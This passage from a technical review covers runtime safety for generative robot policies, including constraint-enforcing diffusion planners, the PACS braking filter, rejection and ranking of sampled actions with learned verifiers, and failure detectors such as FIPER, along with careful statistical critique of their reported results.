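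| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 42.4 | 101 s |
| DiRecT | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 7.7 s |
| GlobMP | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 | 33 s |

Guidance, projection and SafeDiffuser each produced ten plans with safe waypoints, but most of their runs were unsafe. The robust SafeDiffuser planner spent more time in the forbidden regions than the planner with no constraint. A plan that runs along the edge of a forbidden region leaves no room for tracking error, and one with gaps or abrupt turns is hard to follow. In a harder maze with six forbidden regions, guidance and projection each had one safe run in ten.

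These results don't show that projection is safer than guidance in practice, although it is supposed to be stricter. Projection had two more safe runs out of ten, which could easily be chance, and its runs spent about three times as long in the forbidden regions on average. It also took 39 times as long to plan.

The counts of safe runs measure only whether the robot stayed out of the unsafe regions. One method, based on an augmented Lagrangian, was safe in five of ten runs, but its average task score was slightly below zero, while most of the other methods scored between 1 and 1.6. It was probably safe in those five runs because it made hardly any progress on the task.

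Amiri and colleagues ran GlobMP only once in each maze because it gives the same plan every time, so its result is a demonstration rather than an estimate of its success rate. Its route also kept a clearance of 0.4 maze units around the regions, which may explain some of its advantage during execution. The statistical evidence is stronger for DiRecT, a diffusion planner that imposes its constraints during sampling, but its ten runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

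Planning times vary greatly with the implementation. SafeDiffuser took 31 to 146 seconds here but 1.2 seconds in the tests of Yang, Jang and Han. They also measured 10 seconds for the same method when a general-purpose solver solved the quadratic programs. Even 1.2 seconds is too slow for a robot that needs a new action chunk every second.

### Braking on the planned path

A safety filter runs between the policy and the motors while the robot moves, so it can react to a person's hand that enters the robot's path after the policy has finished sampling. These filters are usually reactive and steer the robot away from danger. This can prevent a collision, but it may also move the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited, where the policy behaves unpredictably.

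Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, propose a filter called PACS that never leaves the planned path. It changes only how fast the robot moves along it:

1. The policy samples a chunk of actions, and software turns them into a series of joint positions.
2. A planner finds the fastest smooth motion through those positions that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.
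3. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter reads the positions of nearby people and objects.
4. It considers moving a little further along the path and then braking to a stop, still on the path.
5. It computes everywhere the robot and each object could be during that time, allowing for measurement errors, sensor delay and the object's top speed.
6. If the result meets the safety rule, the robot moves on. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

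The guarantee follows by induction, as with the tightening constraint, but here the induction is over the robot's actual motion. The robot starts in a safe state and never moves on without a verified way to stop. A mechanism that allows an action only when a safe fallback exists is often called a shield.

The safety rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, an industrial standard for robots that work near people. Its stricter form requires the robot to be stationary whenever contact is possible. The other form allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is low enough. In the experiments, the limit was 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 for a hand the robot could trap against something, and 0.001 for an eye. For a moving mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 2.6 cm per second. Neither form prevents a person from bumping into a stopped robot.

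Braking also must not disrupt the policy. On the physical robot, Römer and colleagues gave the policies camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so the inputs are much the same whether the arm is stopped or moving.

Earlier shields of this type accepted only one target position at a time and assumed that the robot would stop there. Given a chunk of actions, the robot must then either stop at every waypoint or skip some. In simulation, a version of PACS that handled each action separately succeeded in 44% of runs, compared with 72% for the version that planned a continuous motion through the chunk.

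### Trials with people

The simulations covered three tasks, including lifting an object, while a ball moved across the table. A reactive filter based on a barrier function succeeded in 4% of runs on average, and PACS in up to 72%. The claim that PACS outperforms reactive methods by up to 68% comes from this difference, which is in percentage points. The reactive filter never succeeded on two of the three tasks, so the size of the gap may reflect that particular filter as much as reactive filters in general.

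PACS succeeded almost as often as the same controller with the safety checks switched off, which succeeded in 70% of runs. However, the policy's usual controller, which had no safety mechanism, succeeded in 91%. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop from 91% to 70%, which was largest on the most precise task, to small errors in converting hand positions into joint angles.

The physical trials used a seven-joint arm for three tasks. In sorting, the robot put red blocks in a box while a person picked up green ones. In the handover, it took a block from a moving hand. In feeding, it put a fork into a mouth, represented in the measured runs by a hole in a printed face. Each row in the table compares 30 runs without the filter to 30 with it.

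| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in violation, no filter | Time in violation, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Handover, diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% | 0% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% | 0% |

Every run without the filter broke the safety rule at some point, even in the handover task, where the success rate was 100%. A violation was a moment when contact was possible at more than the permitted energy, given cautious assumptions about how the person might move, rather than an actual contact or injury.

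The filter and the measurement use the same kind of safety rule, so the counts of zero violations mainly confirm that the software worked as designed. Thirty runs without a violation would by themselves be consistent with a risk of up to 9.5% per run. The proof is stronger support for PACS than the trials, which show that useful work is possible under the proof's conditions.

Römer and colleagues also tested a reactive barrier-function filter on the real arm in the sorting task, where it succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for PACS. Plots of the arm's movements show that the reactive filter pushed it outside the region covered by the demonstrations, often to places from which the policy did not recover. These plots support their explanation for the gap better than the success rates alone do. Each PACS safety check took 0.2 milliseconds.

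Staying on the path is a weakness when the obstacle doesn't move. If the policy draws +3, a filter like PACS could stop the gripper before it reached the obstacle, but waiting would not clear the path. The policy would have to draw a new chunk that goes around the obstacle, and a policy that has collapsed to one route may never do so. Römer and colleagues built PACS for moving objects and leave fixed ones to future work. If stopping is dangerous, the fallback would have to be a manoeuvre that ends somewhere safe.

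### Wrong constraints, missed objects and imperfect control

Every guarantee in this section depends on correct constraints. Gadginmath and colleagues tried using image classifiers as barrier functions to keep a model from generating unwanted content. The classifiers sometimes scored unsafe images as safe, so the filter did not intervene. The formal guarantee still held, because it covers only the set that the barrier function defines.

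Someone also has to decide which constraints apply to each task. Amiri and colleagues used a vision-language model to choose them when they applied GlobMP to correct the actions of two VLAs on a two-armed humanoid. The model processed the scene once at the start and chose constraints such as a region to avoid and a grip to maintain. GlobMP then found a motion close to each sampled chunk that met those constraints. Success rates stayed the same or improved on all four tasks, with nine or ten trials per condition. If the model chose the wrong region, GlobMP would still enforce that choice exactly. Most of the policies' original failures also came from unfamiliar observations, which motion constraints cannot detect.

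PACS depends just as much on perception, because it needs the position of every relevant object to within a known error. If the cameras miss a hand, the filter treats the space as free and lets the arm continue at full speed. PACS also needs a correct upper limit on how fast people move. If that limit is set at 1.6 metres per second and a hand moves at 2, the hand travels 8 cm further than the filter allowed for during a braking time of 0.2 seconds.

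The robot must also respond as modeled. PACS assumes a limit on how far the arm strays from its commanded motion, but a heavy load or a worn brake could make it stray further. GlobMP's constraints on the humanoid's hands hold only approximately, because the software uses a simplified relation between joint angles and hand positions.

The safety of a filtered policy depends on how often the filter's assumptions fail when the policy draws a bad action. Suppose the policy draws a dangerous motion in 1% of encounters with a person, and the cameras miss the person in 0.1%. If the two errors are independent, both happen in one of every 100,000 encounters. But poor lighting can cause both at once. If the policy draws a dangerous motion every time the cameras miss the person, the rate rises to one in 1,000.

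## Tests of rejecting and ranking sampled actions

Projection repairs an unsafe action but may produce one that no demonstrator used. A generative policy can sample many actions for the same observation, so software can instead discard a bad action and sample another. A checker evaluates each sampled action before the robot moves, and the robot executes either the first action that passes (rejection) or the one with the highest score (ranking).

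### Drawing again until an action passes

Rejection amounts to sampling from the policy conditioned on acceptance. If the checker accepts action *a* with probability *c*(*a*, *o*), the executed actions follow

π(*a* | *o*, accepted) = π(*a* | *o*) × *c*(*a*, *o*) / P(accepted | *o*)

For a perfect checker, *c* is 1 for safe actions and 0 for unsafe ones. In the gripper example, it removes the 1% of draws at +3 and keeps the ratio between the other two routes, so 60.6% of executed actions go left and 39.4% go right. It needs 1.01 draws per executed action on average.

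Even a perfect checker can't find a safe action if every sampled candidate is unsafe. If each draw is unsafe with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *N* candidates are unsafe with probability *p*<sup>N</sup>. With *p* = 1%, three draws are all unsafe one time in a million. But if a new object blocks the left route, *p* rises to 61%, and eight draws are all unsafe 1.9% of the time. For a policy that has collapsed to the left route, *p* is then 100% and drawing again never helps. The software therefore needs a fallback, such as braking along a path it has already checked.

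Using the average *p* over many scenes can greatly underestimate how often all the candidates are unsafe. Suppose a policy draws only unsafe actions in one scene out of 100 and none elsewhere. Its average *p* is 1%, which would suggest that all eight candidates are unsafe in one case out of 10<sup>16</sup>, but this happens in 1% of scenes.

Real checkers also make mistakes. Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe, and the checker misses 10% of those and rejects 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 draws, 100 unsafe and 94,050 safe actions pass, so about 0.11% of accepted actions are unsafe. Drawing more candidates does not lower this figure, because every accepted action carries the same risk.

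The same checker protects much less in scenes where the policy is worse:

| Unsafe share of draws | Unsafe share of accepted actions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 49% |

Repeated rejections are therefore a warning that many of the policy's draws may be unsafe. If the checker's errors are independent, it rejects three draws in a row 0.02% of the time when 1% of draws are unsafe, and 54% of the time when 90% are. After several rejections, stopping may be safer than executing the next action that passes.

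### How ranking can favour the checker's errors

An action can get a high score because it is good or because the checker overrates it. With more candidates, the checker is more likely to badly overrate at least one.

In the worst case, the unsafe actions that the checker misses score higher than every safe action. They make up 0.1% of draws in the example above, so ranking N candidates selects one of them with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>N</sup>. That is 0.8% for eight candidates and 6.2% for 64. With 11 or more candidates, ranking is riskier than executing a single unchecked draw, while the risk with plain rejection stays at 0.11%.

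Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) observed a milder form of this effect in *RoboMonkey* when they tested V-GPS, an earlier method that ranks actions with a value function learned by offline reinforcement learning. They measured error as the distance between the chosen action and the demonstrator's. The error of V-GPS fell as the number of candidates grew to eight, then rose. The error of the RoboMonkey verifier kept falling up to 64 candidates, where it was 21% below that of OpenVLA's most likely action. Because the test measures imitation, it does not rule out that the verifier occasionally overrates a dangerous action.

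### RoboMonkey's fitted proposal

RoboMonkey chooses each movement as follows:

1. Draw five actions from OpenVLA. Each is one small movement, with three numbers for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the translations and rotations.
3. Decide by majority vote whether the gripper opens or closes.
4. Draw 16 new candidates from the Gaussian and give them all the same gripper command.
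5. Score each candidate with a seven-billion-parameter verifier, which sees the camera image and the instruction, and execute the one with the highest score.

Drawing from the Gaussian is much faster than running OpenVLA 16 times. One decision takes about 650 milliseconds, so the robot makes about 1.5 decisions a second.

In simulated tasks similar to the training data, RoboMonkey succeeded in 47.5% of runs, nine percentage points more than OpenVLA. Kwok and colleagues report the best of several settings for each task, which probably inflates this result. On LIBERO's long tasks, success rose from 49.8% to 56.5%.

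The fitted Gaussian can blend modes. Suppose three of five gripper draws go to −10 cm and two go to +10 cm. The Gaussian then has a mean of −2 cm and a standard deviation of 9.8 cm, and 31% of its draws hit the obstacle. That is an average of five collisions among the 16 new candidates, although none of the original five draws collided. Five draws from the perfect imitator include both routes about nine times in ten. The separate vote on the gripper can also pair one strategy's movement with another's gripper command.

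Kwok and colleagues found that candidates from the Gaussian were nearly as good as candidates from OpenVLA itself. However, they assumed an ideal verifier that always picks the candidate closest to the demonstrator's action, so bad candidates did not affect the result. The danger is also smaller when each action is a single short movement, because two routes may hardly differ over that distance. It would be greater for a policy that commits to a whole chunk of actions.

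RoboMonkey's verifier may not reject these blends, because of how it learns. For each recorded situation, the training procedure compares pairs of sampled actions and labels the one closer to the demonstrator's action as the winner. The main part of the training loss is

−log σ(*R*(winner) − *R*(loser))

where *R* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability.

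In the gripper example, suppose a training comparison pairs a collision at 0 cm with the safe right-hand route at +10 cm. When the demonstrator went left, the collision is 10 cm from the demonstrated action and the safe route is 20 cm away, so the collision is ranked higher. Because most demonstrators went left, an ideal verifier trained on these comparisons scores the collision above the safe right-hand route. It still scores the left route highest, so the error matters only when no candidate is close to that route.

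### Choosing by density

*KDPE* (Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues, 2025) draws several trajectories from a diffusion policy and filters out isolated ones, without fitting a new proposal distribution. It estimates how densely the trajectories cluster by placing a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each one and adding the bumps together. The kernel covers the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the state of the gripper. KDPE did better overall than the plain diffusion policy in simulation and in three real-robot experiments, one of which involved sorting cubes with more than one valid strategy.

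Selecting an existing sample cannot create a new bridge action, whereas RoboMonkey's Gaussian can. It would also usually discard the rare gripper draws at +3, because they have few neighbours.

But density measures how common an action is, not how safe it is. Suppose 60% of a policy's draws go left and 40% go right, with the same spread in each direction. A new object that the policy does not recognise blocks the left route. Executing a single draw causes a collision 60% of the time. Choosing from the densest cluster among 15 draws raises this to 79%, and taking more draws raises it further.

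A small cluster can even be the densest if its actions are nearly identical. Suppose 10% of draws have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm and the other 90% have a standard deviation of 3 cm. With a narrow enough kernel, the smaller cluster's peak density is about three times that of the larger one. A mistake that demonstrators always make in the same way could therefore rank above a safe movement that varies.

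### Selection without a trained verifier

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, rank candidates by the policy's own confidence. Their method, MG-Select, works with token-by-token VLAs. For token *i*, let *P*<sub>i</sub> be the model's predicted distribution and *Q*<sub>i</sub> the distribution it predicts when the instruction or the robot's state is hidden. A candidate's score is

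Σ<sub>i</sub> KL(*Q*<sub>i</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>i</sub>)

A high score means the hidden information strongly affects the prediction. For π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates actions one token at a time, the sum covers the first five tokens. The full method also retrains the policy with some inputs hidden, so that *Q*<sub>i</sub> is meaningful.

In 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the retrained policy succeeded 43.8% of the time with one random draw and 48.1% when MG-Select chose among four candidates. Choosing the most likely of four candidates gave 46.8%. Extra candidates added little, with success rates of 46.1% for 16 and 48.4% for 64.

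On another benchmark, SIMPLER, Jang and colleagues compared MG-Select with RoboMonkey's verifier. Both methods used four candidates and no fitted Gaussian. MG-Select succeeded in 50.3% of runs and took 880 milliseconds per decision, while the verifier succeeded in 50.7% and took 1,195 milliseconds. The original policy succeeded in 46.9% and took 616 milliseconds.

These gains may come from the retraining rather than the selection. A version of MG-Select that uses only the first token's score cannot rank the candidates, because the model has not sampled anything yet and the score is the same for all of them. On SIMPLER, that version succeeded in 52.1% of runs, slightly more than the standard one. In the kitchen tasks, it succeeded in 44.1%, about the same as a single draw, so the selection does seem to help there.

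*Test-Time Improvement of VLA Policies via Selected Diffusion Noise* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing among actions sampled from diffusion and flow policies. The method draws 12 action chunks from the real camera image and 12 from a copy with the target object blacked out. A chunk scores well if it is close to the other chunks from the real image and far from those from the blacked-out copy. The robot executes the smoothest of the three or five best-scoring chunks.

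This selection targets mistakes such as carrying an empty gripper to the plate after a failed grasp. With π0, it raised average success on nine simulated tasks from 63.9% to 72.6%. But a smooth movement can still hit an obstacle, and a robot that knocks over a glass while reaching for the right object may score well on both tests.

### Checking geometry

Two candidate movements can look alike in a camera image even though only one clears an obstacle. *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its verifier estimated depth as well as colour. The verifier first reasons in words about where the gripper and the objects are, then about whether the action brings the task closer to completion, and then gives a score.

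With OpenVLA and eight candidate actions, VeriSpace raised success on SIMPLER from 37.0% to 55.0%, while RoboMonkey reached only 40.5%. VeriSpace without depth reached 42.0%, which suggests that geometry accounts for much of the gain. Using 32 candidates instead of eight added only one percentage point and increased the checking time, although Zhao, Guo and colleagues limited the delay by dividing the work among several GPUs.

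With the stronger π0-FAST, success rose only from 57.0% to 60.5%, a difference of seven runs in 200 that could easily be due to chance. Like RoboMonkey's verifier, VeriSpace's learns its preferences from distance to the demonstrator's action. Depth may help it recognise a collision, but the preference labels do not mark a collision as worse than a harmless deviation of the same size.

### A fast verifier trained on outcomes

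Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, built HDH, a verifier with only about 845,000 parameters. For each simulated task, they ran π0.5 100 times and labelled every action in a run by whether the run eventually succeeded. HDH estimates the probability of success if the robot executes a given action and then continues as usual. It also receives a summary of the robot's observations at up to three earlier decisions and the actions the robot executed after each one.

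HDH chooses between two candidate actions. In simulation it succeeded in 82.3% of runs, compared with 78.8% for a single draw and 77.5% for a random choice between the two candidates. With 600 runs per method, the gain of 3.5 points over a single draw could be due to chance. The median time per decision, including the simulator, rose from 681 to 718 milliseconds. GPT-5 and GPT-6 did no better as verifiers; GPT-5 took 27.7 seconds and GPT-6 took 7.4 seconds.

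The real-robot tests are stronger evidence. Over 150 runs per method, HDH raised average success from 44.7% to 67.3%. In some runs, the original policy closed the gripper before reaching a soft toy, whereas the robot with HDH kept approaching.

Labelling whole runs gives imprecise information about individual actions, because a good grasp early in a failed run counts as a failure. On the real robot, Hsieh and colleagues also labelled a run a failure if the operator intervened. This may teach HDH to avoid some dangerous actions, but the label is the same whether the operator prevented an injury or the robot dropped the toy.

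### Predicting what each action will do

*DreamAvoid* (2026) presents a slower method that predicts the consequences of each candidate:

1. A small network watches for critical moments, such as the last second or two before a plug touches a socket.
2. The policy draws eight action chunks, with extra noise added during sampling to make them more varied.
3. A world model, which predicts video from actions, generates a short video for each chunk.
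4. Another network predicts how much progress each chunk will make, and the robot executes the one with the highest score.

One such intervention takes about 2.13 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating video, while the robot holds its position. The system intervenes one to three times per run.

Across 160 runs on four real tasks, the full method succeeded 72.5% of the time and the original policy 48.8%. Choosing randomly among the same eight candidates succeeded 45.0% of the time, so the gain came from the scoring and not from the extra variety alone. The same scorer succeeded 57.5% of the time when it used ordinary samples instead of the noisier ones.

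A preliminary test on 40 recorded attempts to plug in a charger directly measured how often a checker accepts failures and rejects successes. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general vision-language model, judged whether each attempt would fail. When it received joint angles as text, it caught all 22 failures but also rejected 17 of the 18 successes, so a robot using it would nearly always need its fallback. When it received predicted videos, it caught 16 failures and rejected only two successes. Of the attempts it accepted with video, 27% failed, compared with 55% of all attempts.

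*DreamAvoid* also includes an audit of the full method's 44 failed runs. In two of them, the system intervened too late or not at all. In 36 of the other 42, the action that caused the failure scored low enough to count as hazardous, but the robot executed it because the other seven candidates scored no higher and the system had no fallback. A rule to stop in such cases would have blocked all 36 actions, but the audit did not cover successful runs, so it does not show how many of those the rule would also have stopped.

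These cases suggest that bad candidates tend to occur together. The original policy failed in 51% of runs. If each candidate were independently bad with that probability, all eight would be bad about 0.5% of the time, but all eight scored below the threshold in at least 36 of 160 runs, or 22%. The comparison is rough, because a low score does not always mean failure and some runs had several interventions. Still, the result is consistent with a policy that does well in most situations but samples almost no useful actions in a few.

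### Task success and safety constraints

The table compares average success on real robots with and without selection. The tasks and policies differ between rows, so the table does not show which method is best.

| Method | What the score rewards | Candidates | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonkey, Kwok and colleagues | closeness to the demonstrator's action | 16 | 35.0% | 60.0% |
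| MG-Select, Jang and colleagues | the policy's confidence | 4 or 8 | 37.5% | 47.9% |
| Noise selection, Nguyen and colleagues | dependence on the target, then smoothness | 12 | 30.0% | 48.3% |
| VeriSpace, Zhao, Guo and colleagues | closeness to the demonstrator's action | 8 | 57.3% | 72.3% |
| HDH, Hsieh and colleagues | eventual task success | 2 | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| *DreamAvoid* | predicted progress | 8 | 48.8% | 72.5% |

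The improvements are consistent, though some tests were small. RoboMonkey's 25-point gain comes from 40 runs per method, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 46 points.

None of these scores tests whether an action meets a stated safety constraint. *DreamAvoid* comes closest, because its training labels give the lowest possible value to irreversible failures such as dropped objects and severe collisions. But the paper states that the method does not provide certified collision avoidance, and it calls for independent safety mechanisms.

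A checker that predicts success perfectly can still accept many unsafe actions. In Wu and colleagues' block-stacking test, at least two-thirds of π0.5's successful runs were unsafe, and such a checker would have accepted all of them.

A constraint checker tests, for example, whether the planned motion stays 5 cm from an obstacle or whether the robot can stop before it touches a person. The braking check in PACS is one such test. A constraint checker needs no examples of failure, but it does need correct constraints and accurate positions. It will also accept a robot that stands still and never finishes its task.

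The two kinds of checker can work together if the software applies the constraint first. It discards every candidate that breaks the constraint, ranks the rest by predicted success, and uses the fallback if none remain. An inflated success score can then make the software choose an action that wastes time or fails at the task, but not one that the constraint checker has correctly rejected. Adding the two scores instead would remove this protection, because a high enough success score can outweigh a predicted collision.

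The software's observations also become outdated while it chooses an action. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels about 1 metre in the 650 milliseconds RoboMonkey takes, and 3.4 metres during one of *DreamAvoid*'s interventions. A robot working near people therefore still needs a fast safety filter while it executes the chosen action.

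## Failure detection and safety records on physical robots

A robot with a checker and a safety filter can still fail in ways that neither covers, so a person often stands by with an emergency stop during laboratory trials. Failure detectors automate part of that person's job by monitoring a run and raising an alarm when it seems to be failing.

### From operators' stops to measured violations

*3D Diffusion Policy* (Ze, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of operators having to stop diffusion policies on real robots. It compared three policies, which received camera images, depth images, or a point cloud (a set of 3D points on the surfaces in view). Each policy had ten trials on each of four tasks, such as rolling up modelling clay or pouring from a bowl. The camera-image and depth-image policies often behaved so unpredictably that operators stopped them to protect the robot,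 which counted as a safety violation. The point-cloud policy rarely needed stopping and succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 35% for camera images and 20% for depth images.

The researchers called their safety assessment "primarily qualitative". Stopping the robot depends on the operator's judgement, and after a stop no one can tell whether the movement would have caused damage. All three policies used diffusion to sample their actions, so sampling alone cannot explain why two of them behaved much worse than the third.

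Later studies recorded safety more systematically. In the PACS trials, Römer and colleagues measured how much of the time the arm broke a contact rule. *HazardArena* (2026) tests π0 on a real arm with safe and unsafe instructions, using harmless stand-ins such as a disconnected power strip and a soft mannequin. Experimenters label from video whether the robot completed the hazardous action, began it and stalled, carried out part of it, or did not engage. These labels capture near misses, but the hazard comes from the instruction, so the trials do not isolate the effect of sampling.

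*SafeFlow* (2026) tested a humanoid robot whose movements came from a flow-based generator. When a prompt asked for a double backflip, a safety gate blocked the generated motion and the robot stood still. In a separate test, the robot performed motions for three commands, with five ten-second trials each, and never fell or needed an operator to step in. Fifteen trials without a fall are consistent with a fall risk of up to 18% per trial. The robot was also replaying motions generated beforehand, so the test provides little evidence about how often newly sampled motions would make it fall.

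### How FIPER raises an alarm

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built FIPER, a detector that needs no examples of failure. It works as follows:

1. **Score how unfamiliar the observation is.** A network with fixed random weights turns the policy's encoded observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from successful runs. Its error is usually small for familiar observations and larger for new ones.
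2. **Score the spread of sampled actions.** The policy draws between 30 and 256 action chunks from the same observation. For each future step, software sorts the predicted hand positions into the cells of a grid and calculates the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of positions in a cell. It adds up the entropies over the chunk.
3. **Sum each score over recent predictions**, so that one odd moment has less effect.
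4. **Compare each sum with a threshold** set from successful runs.
5. **Raise an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.**

Entropy is a better measure of uncertainty than variance for multimodal policies. On a grid with 1 cm cells, if half the sampled gripper positions are at −10 cm and half are at +10 cm, the entropy is 1 bit and the variance is 100 cm². If the samples are spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, the entropy rises to 3 bits but the variance falls to about 5 cm². The policy with two clear routes is therefore less uncertain by entropy but more uncertain by variance.

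Raising an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's actions vary reduces false alarms. A policy may perform well in an unfamiliar scene, and its actions may vary in a familiar one because the demonstrators' actions varied there too.

### What FIPER caught

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. In the real tasks, a robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape or pushed a chair under a table. They altered many of the scenes to cause failures, for example by twisting the rope so it bent differently. The alarm time in the table is averaged over the failures caught and given as a share of the longest allowed run.

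| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, simulated | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking, simulated | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Push-T, simulated | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Pretzel, real | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Chair, real | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Average of tasks | | 92% | 35% | 30% |

FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy of the methods compared, 78%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. The 78% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type using its performance on these same tasks. The tests on real robots were also small. FIPER caught all ten failed pretzel runs, which is consistent with missing up to 26% of such failures.

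The false alarms would matter more for a robot that rarely fails. If only 1% of runs fail and the average rates in the table still hold, 10,000 runs would produce 92 correct alarms and 3,465 false ones. Fewer than 3% of the alarms would be correct, so an operator may start ignoring them.

Alarm time is measured from the start of the run, so an early alarm may still come too late to prevent harm. If a robot drops a glass a tenth of the way through a run, the average alarm sounds after the damage is done.

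### What the conformal guarantee covers

FIPER can set its thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often a successful run causes an alarm. The simplest version takes the highest score from each of several successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among them. With ten earlier runs, the chance that its highest score exceeds all the others is at most 1/11, so setting the threshold at the highest of the ten scores limits false alarms to about 9%. A 1% limit requires at least 99 successful runs.

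The real tasks had only ten successful runs for calibration. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, but by this argument ten runs can guarantee only the 10% target. They also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity score, although the proof requires separate runs.

Moreover, the results in the table use a more sensitive threshold that the guarantee does not cover. With the two types that it does cover, FIPER caught fewer failures:

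| Threshold | Guarantee | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies over the run, conformal | yes | 72% | 16% |
| Constant, conformal | yes | 59% | 13% |
| Varies over the run, more sensitive | no | 92% | 35% |

Even with conformal thresholds, the measured rates exceeded their targets, probably in part because the tests included altered scenes. The conformal guarantee applies only when new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately altered examples can make detectors more reliable when conditions change.

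The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. The guarantee also counts every successful run as normal, even one in which the robot scraped someone's hand on the way to its goal. Including such runs in the calibration data can raise the threshold and make the detector less sensitive to the same behaviour later.

### Detecting failures from observations or actions alone

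FAIL-Detect, from Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, also learns only from successful runs. Its most consistent score uses the observation alone. A flow model learns to turn encoded observations *O* into Gaussian noise, and the detector takes one full step with the learned velocity *f*:

*Z* = *O* + *f*(*O*, 0)

The score is ‖*Z*‖², and a high value triggers an alarm. Xu and colleagues expect *Z* to resemble a random noise sample when the observation is familiar. But one full step with an ideal velocity gives the mean, as it does for a one-step policy, so *Z* would be zero, the mean of the noise. The score can still work, because a trained network's *Z* is likely to be further from zero on observations unlike its training data.

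On two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, balanced accuracy averaged about 74%. This average uses the best of several scores in each case, so an engineer who had to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. When the researchers changed the towel or added an unfamiliar object, thresholds from the original scene sometimes flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Recalibrating helped, but it required successful runs in the new setting.

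Xu and colleagues name poor sampling from the action distribution as one cause of failure. A score based only on observations cannot detect a poorly sampled action until that action has changed what the robot sees. In one simulated example, the alarm came when a part slipped from the gripper. That may be soon enough to stop the robot from continuing without the part, but not to prevent the drop.

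*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects failures using only the policy's actions. For each action chunk, it computes the chunk's size and its mean squared difference from the previous chunk where the two overlap. A small network trained on labelled successes and failures turns the history of these two numbers into a probability of failure. The detector needs no extra samples from the policy and takes about 3 milliseconds.

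The overlap measure is well suited to detecting mode switching. If one chunk sends the gripper to −10 cm and the next to +10 cm, the squared difference is 400 cm². But the difference is zero if both chunks send it to +3 cm, even though the gripper is about to hit the obstacle.

In simulation, ActProbe had an average AUC of 75.8% using only the first quarter of each run. It did much worse on a real robot. Huang and colleagues recorded 24 runs of a humanoid picking up a pear or a milk carton, then replayed the actions through detectors trained in simulation. ActProbe classified 11 runs correctly, compared with five and one for two rival methods, but always predicting the more common outcome would have been right at least 12 times. Because they ran the detectors afterwards, the test also does not show whether an alarm would have come early enough for someone to intervene.

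### Wide spread and rare dangers

Sampled actions may vary because the policy has learned several good routes or because it has not learned what to do. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty by keeping the initial noise fixed and slightly changing the network's weights. If small changes to the weights lead to very different actions, the training data probably did not determine the policy's behaviour well in that situation.

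They tested this with π0.5 on altered versions of LIBERO. In one set of tasks with moved objects, the plain variance of sampled actions separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.961 for changing the weights. In another, the variance reached only 0.484, slightly worse than chance, while FIPER's entropy score reached 0.428 and changing the weights gave 0.640. The entropy score may have been at a disadvantage here because it had only five samples per observation, far fewer than in the original tests.

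Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, detect failures by comparing the velocities predicted by a small group of flow networks. They report accuracy 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. They also argue that an unfamiliar observation is not by itself a reliable sign of failure for policies trained on large and varied datasets.

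None of these measures solves the problem of a rare unsafe mode. In the gripper example, the entropy of the perfect imitator's three clusters is 1.04 bits, and removing the unsafe cluster lowers it only to 0.97. A batch of 32 draws misses the unsafe cluster 72% of the time, and the next draw can still come from it. Networks trained on the same demonstrations may also all learn the 1% cluster, so they would agree with one another even though each could hit the obstacle.

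FIPER's rule makes this case even harder to detect. The demonstrations that clipped the obstacle came from the same observation as the safe ones, so the scene is familiar. If the unfamiliarity score stays below its threshold, FIPER raises no alarm before the collision, even when the sampled actions vary widely.

### Tracing an accident to a draw

These laboratory studies do not show whether a sampled action has ever injured someone or led to a recall outside the laboratory. An incident report could settle this only if, besides describing the collision, it included evidence of whether the accident came from an unlucky sample or from a policy that would have caused it almost every time.

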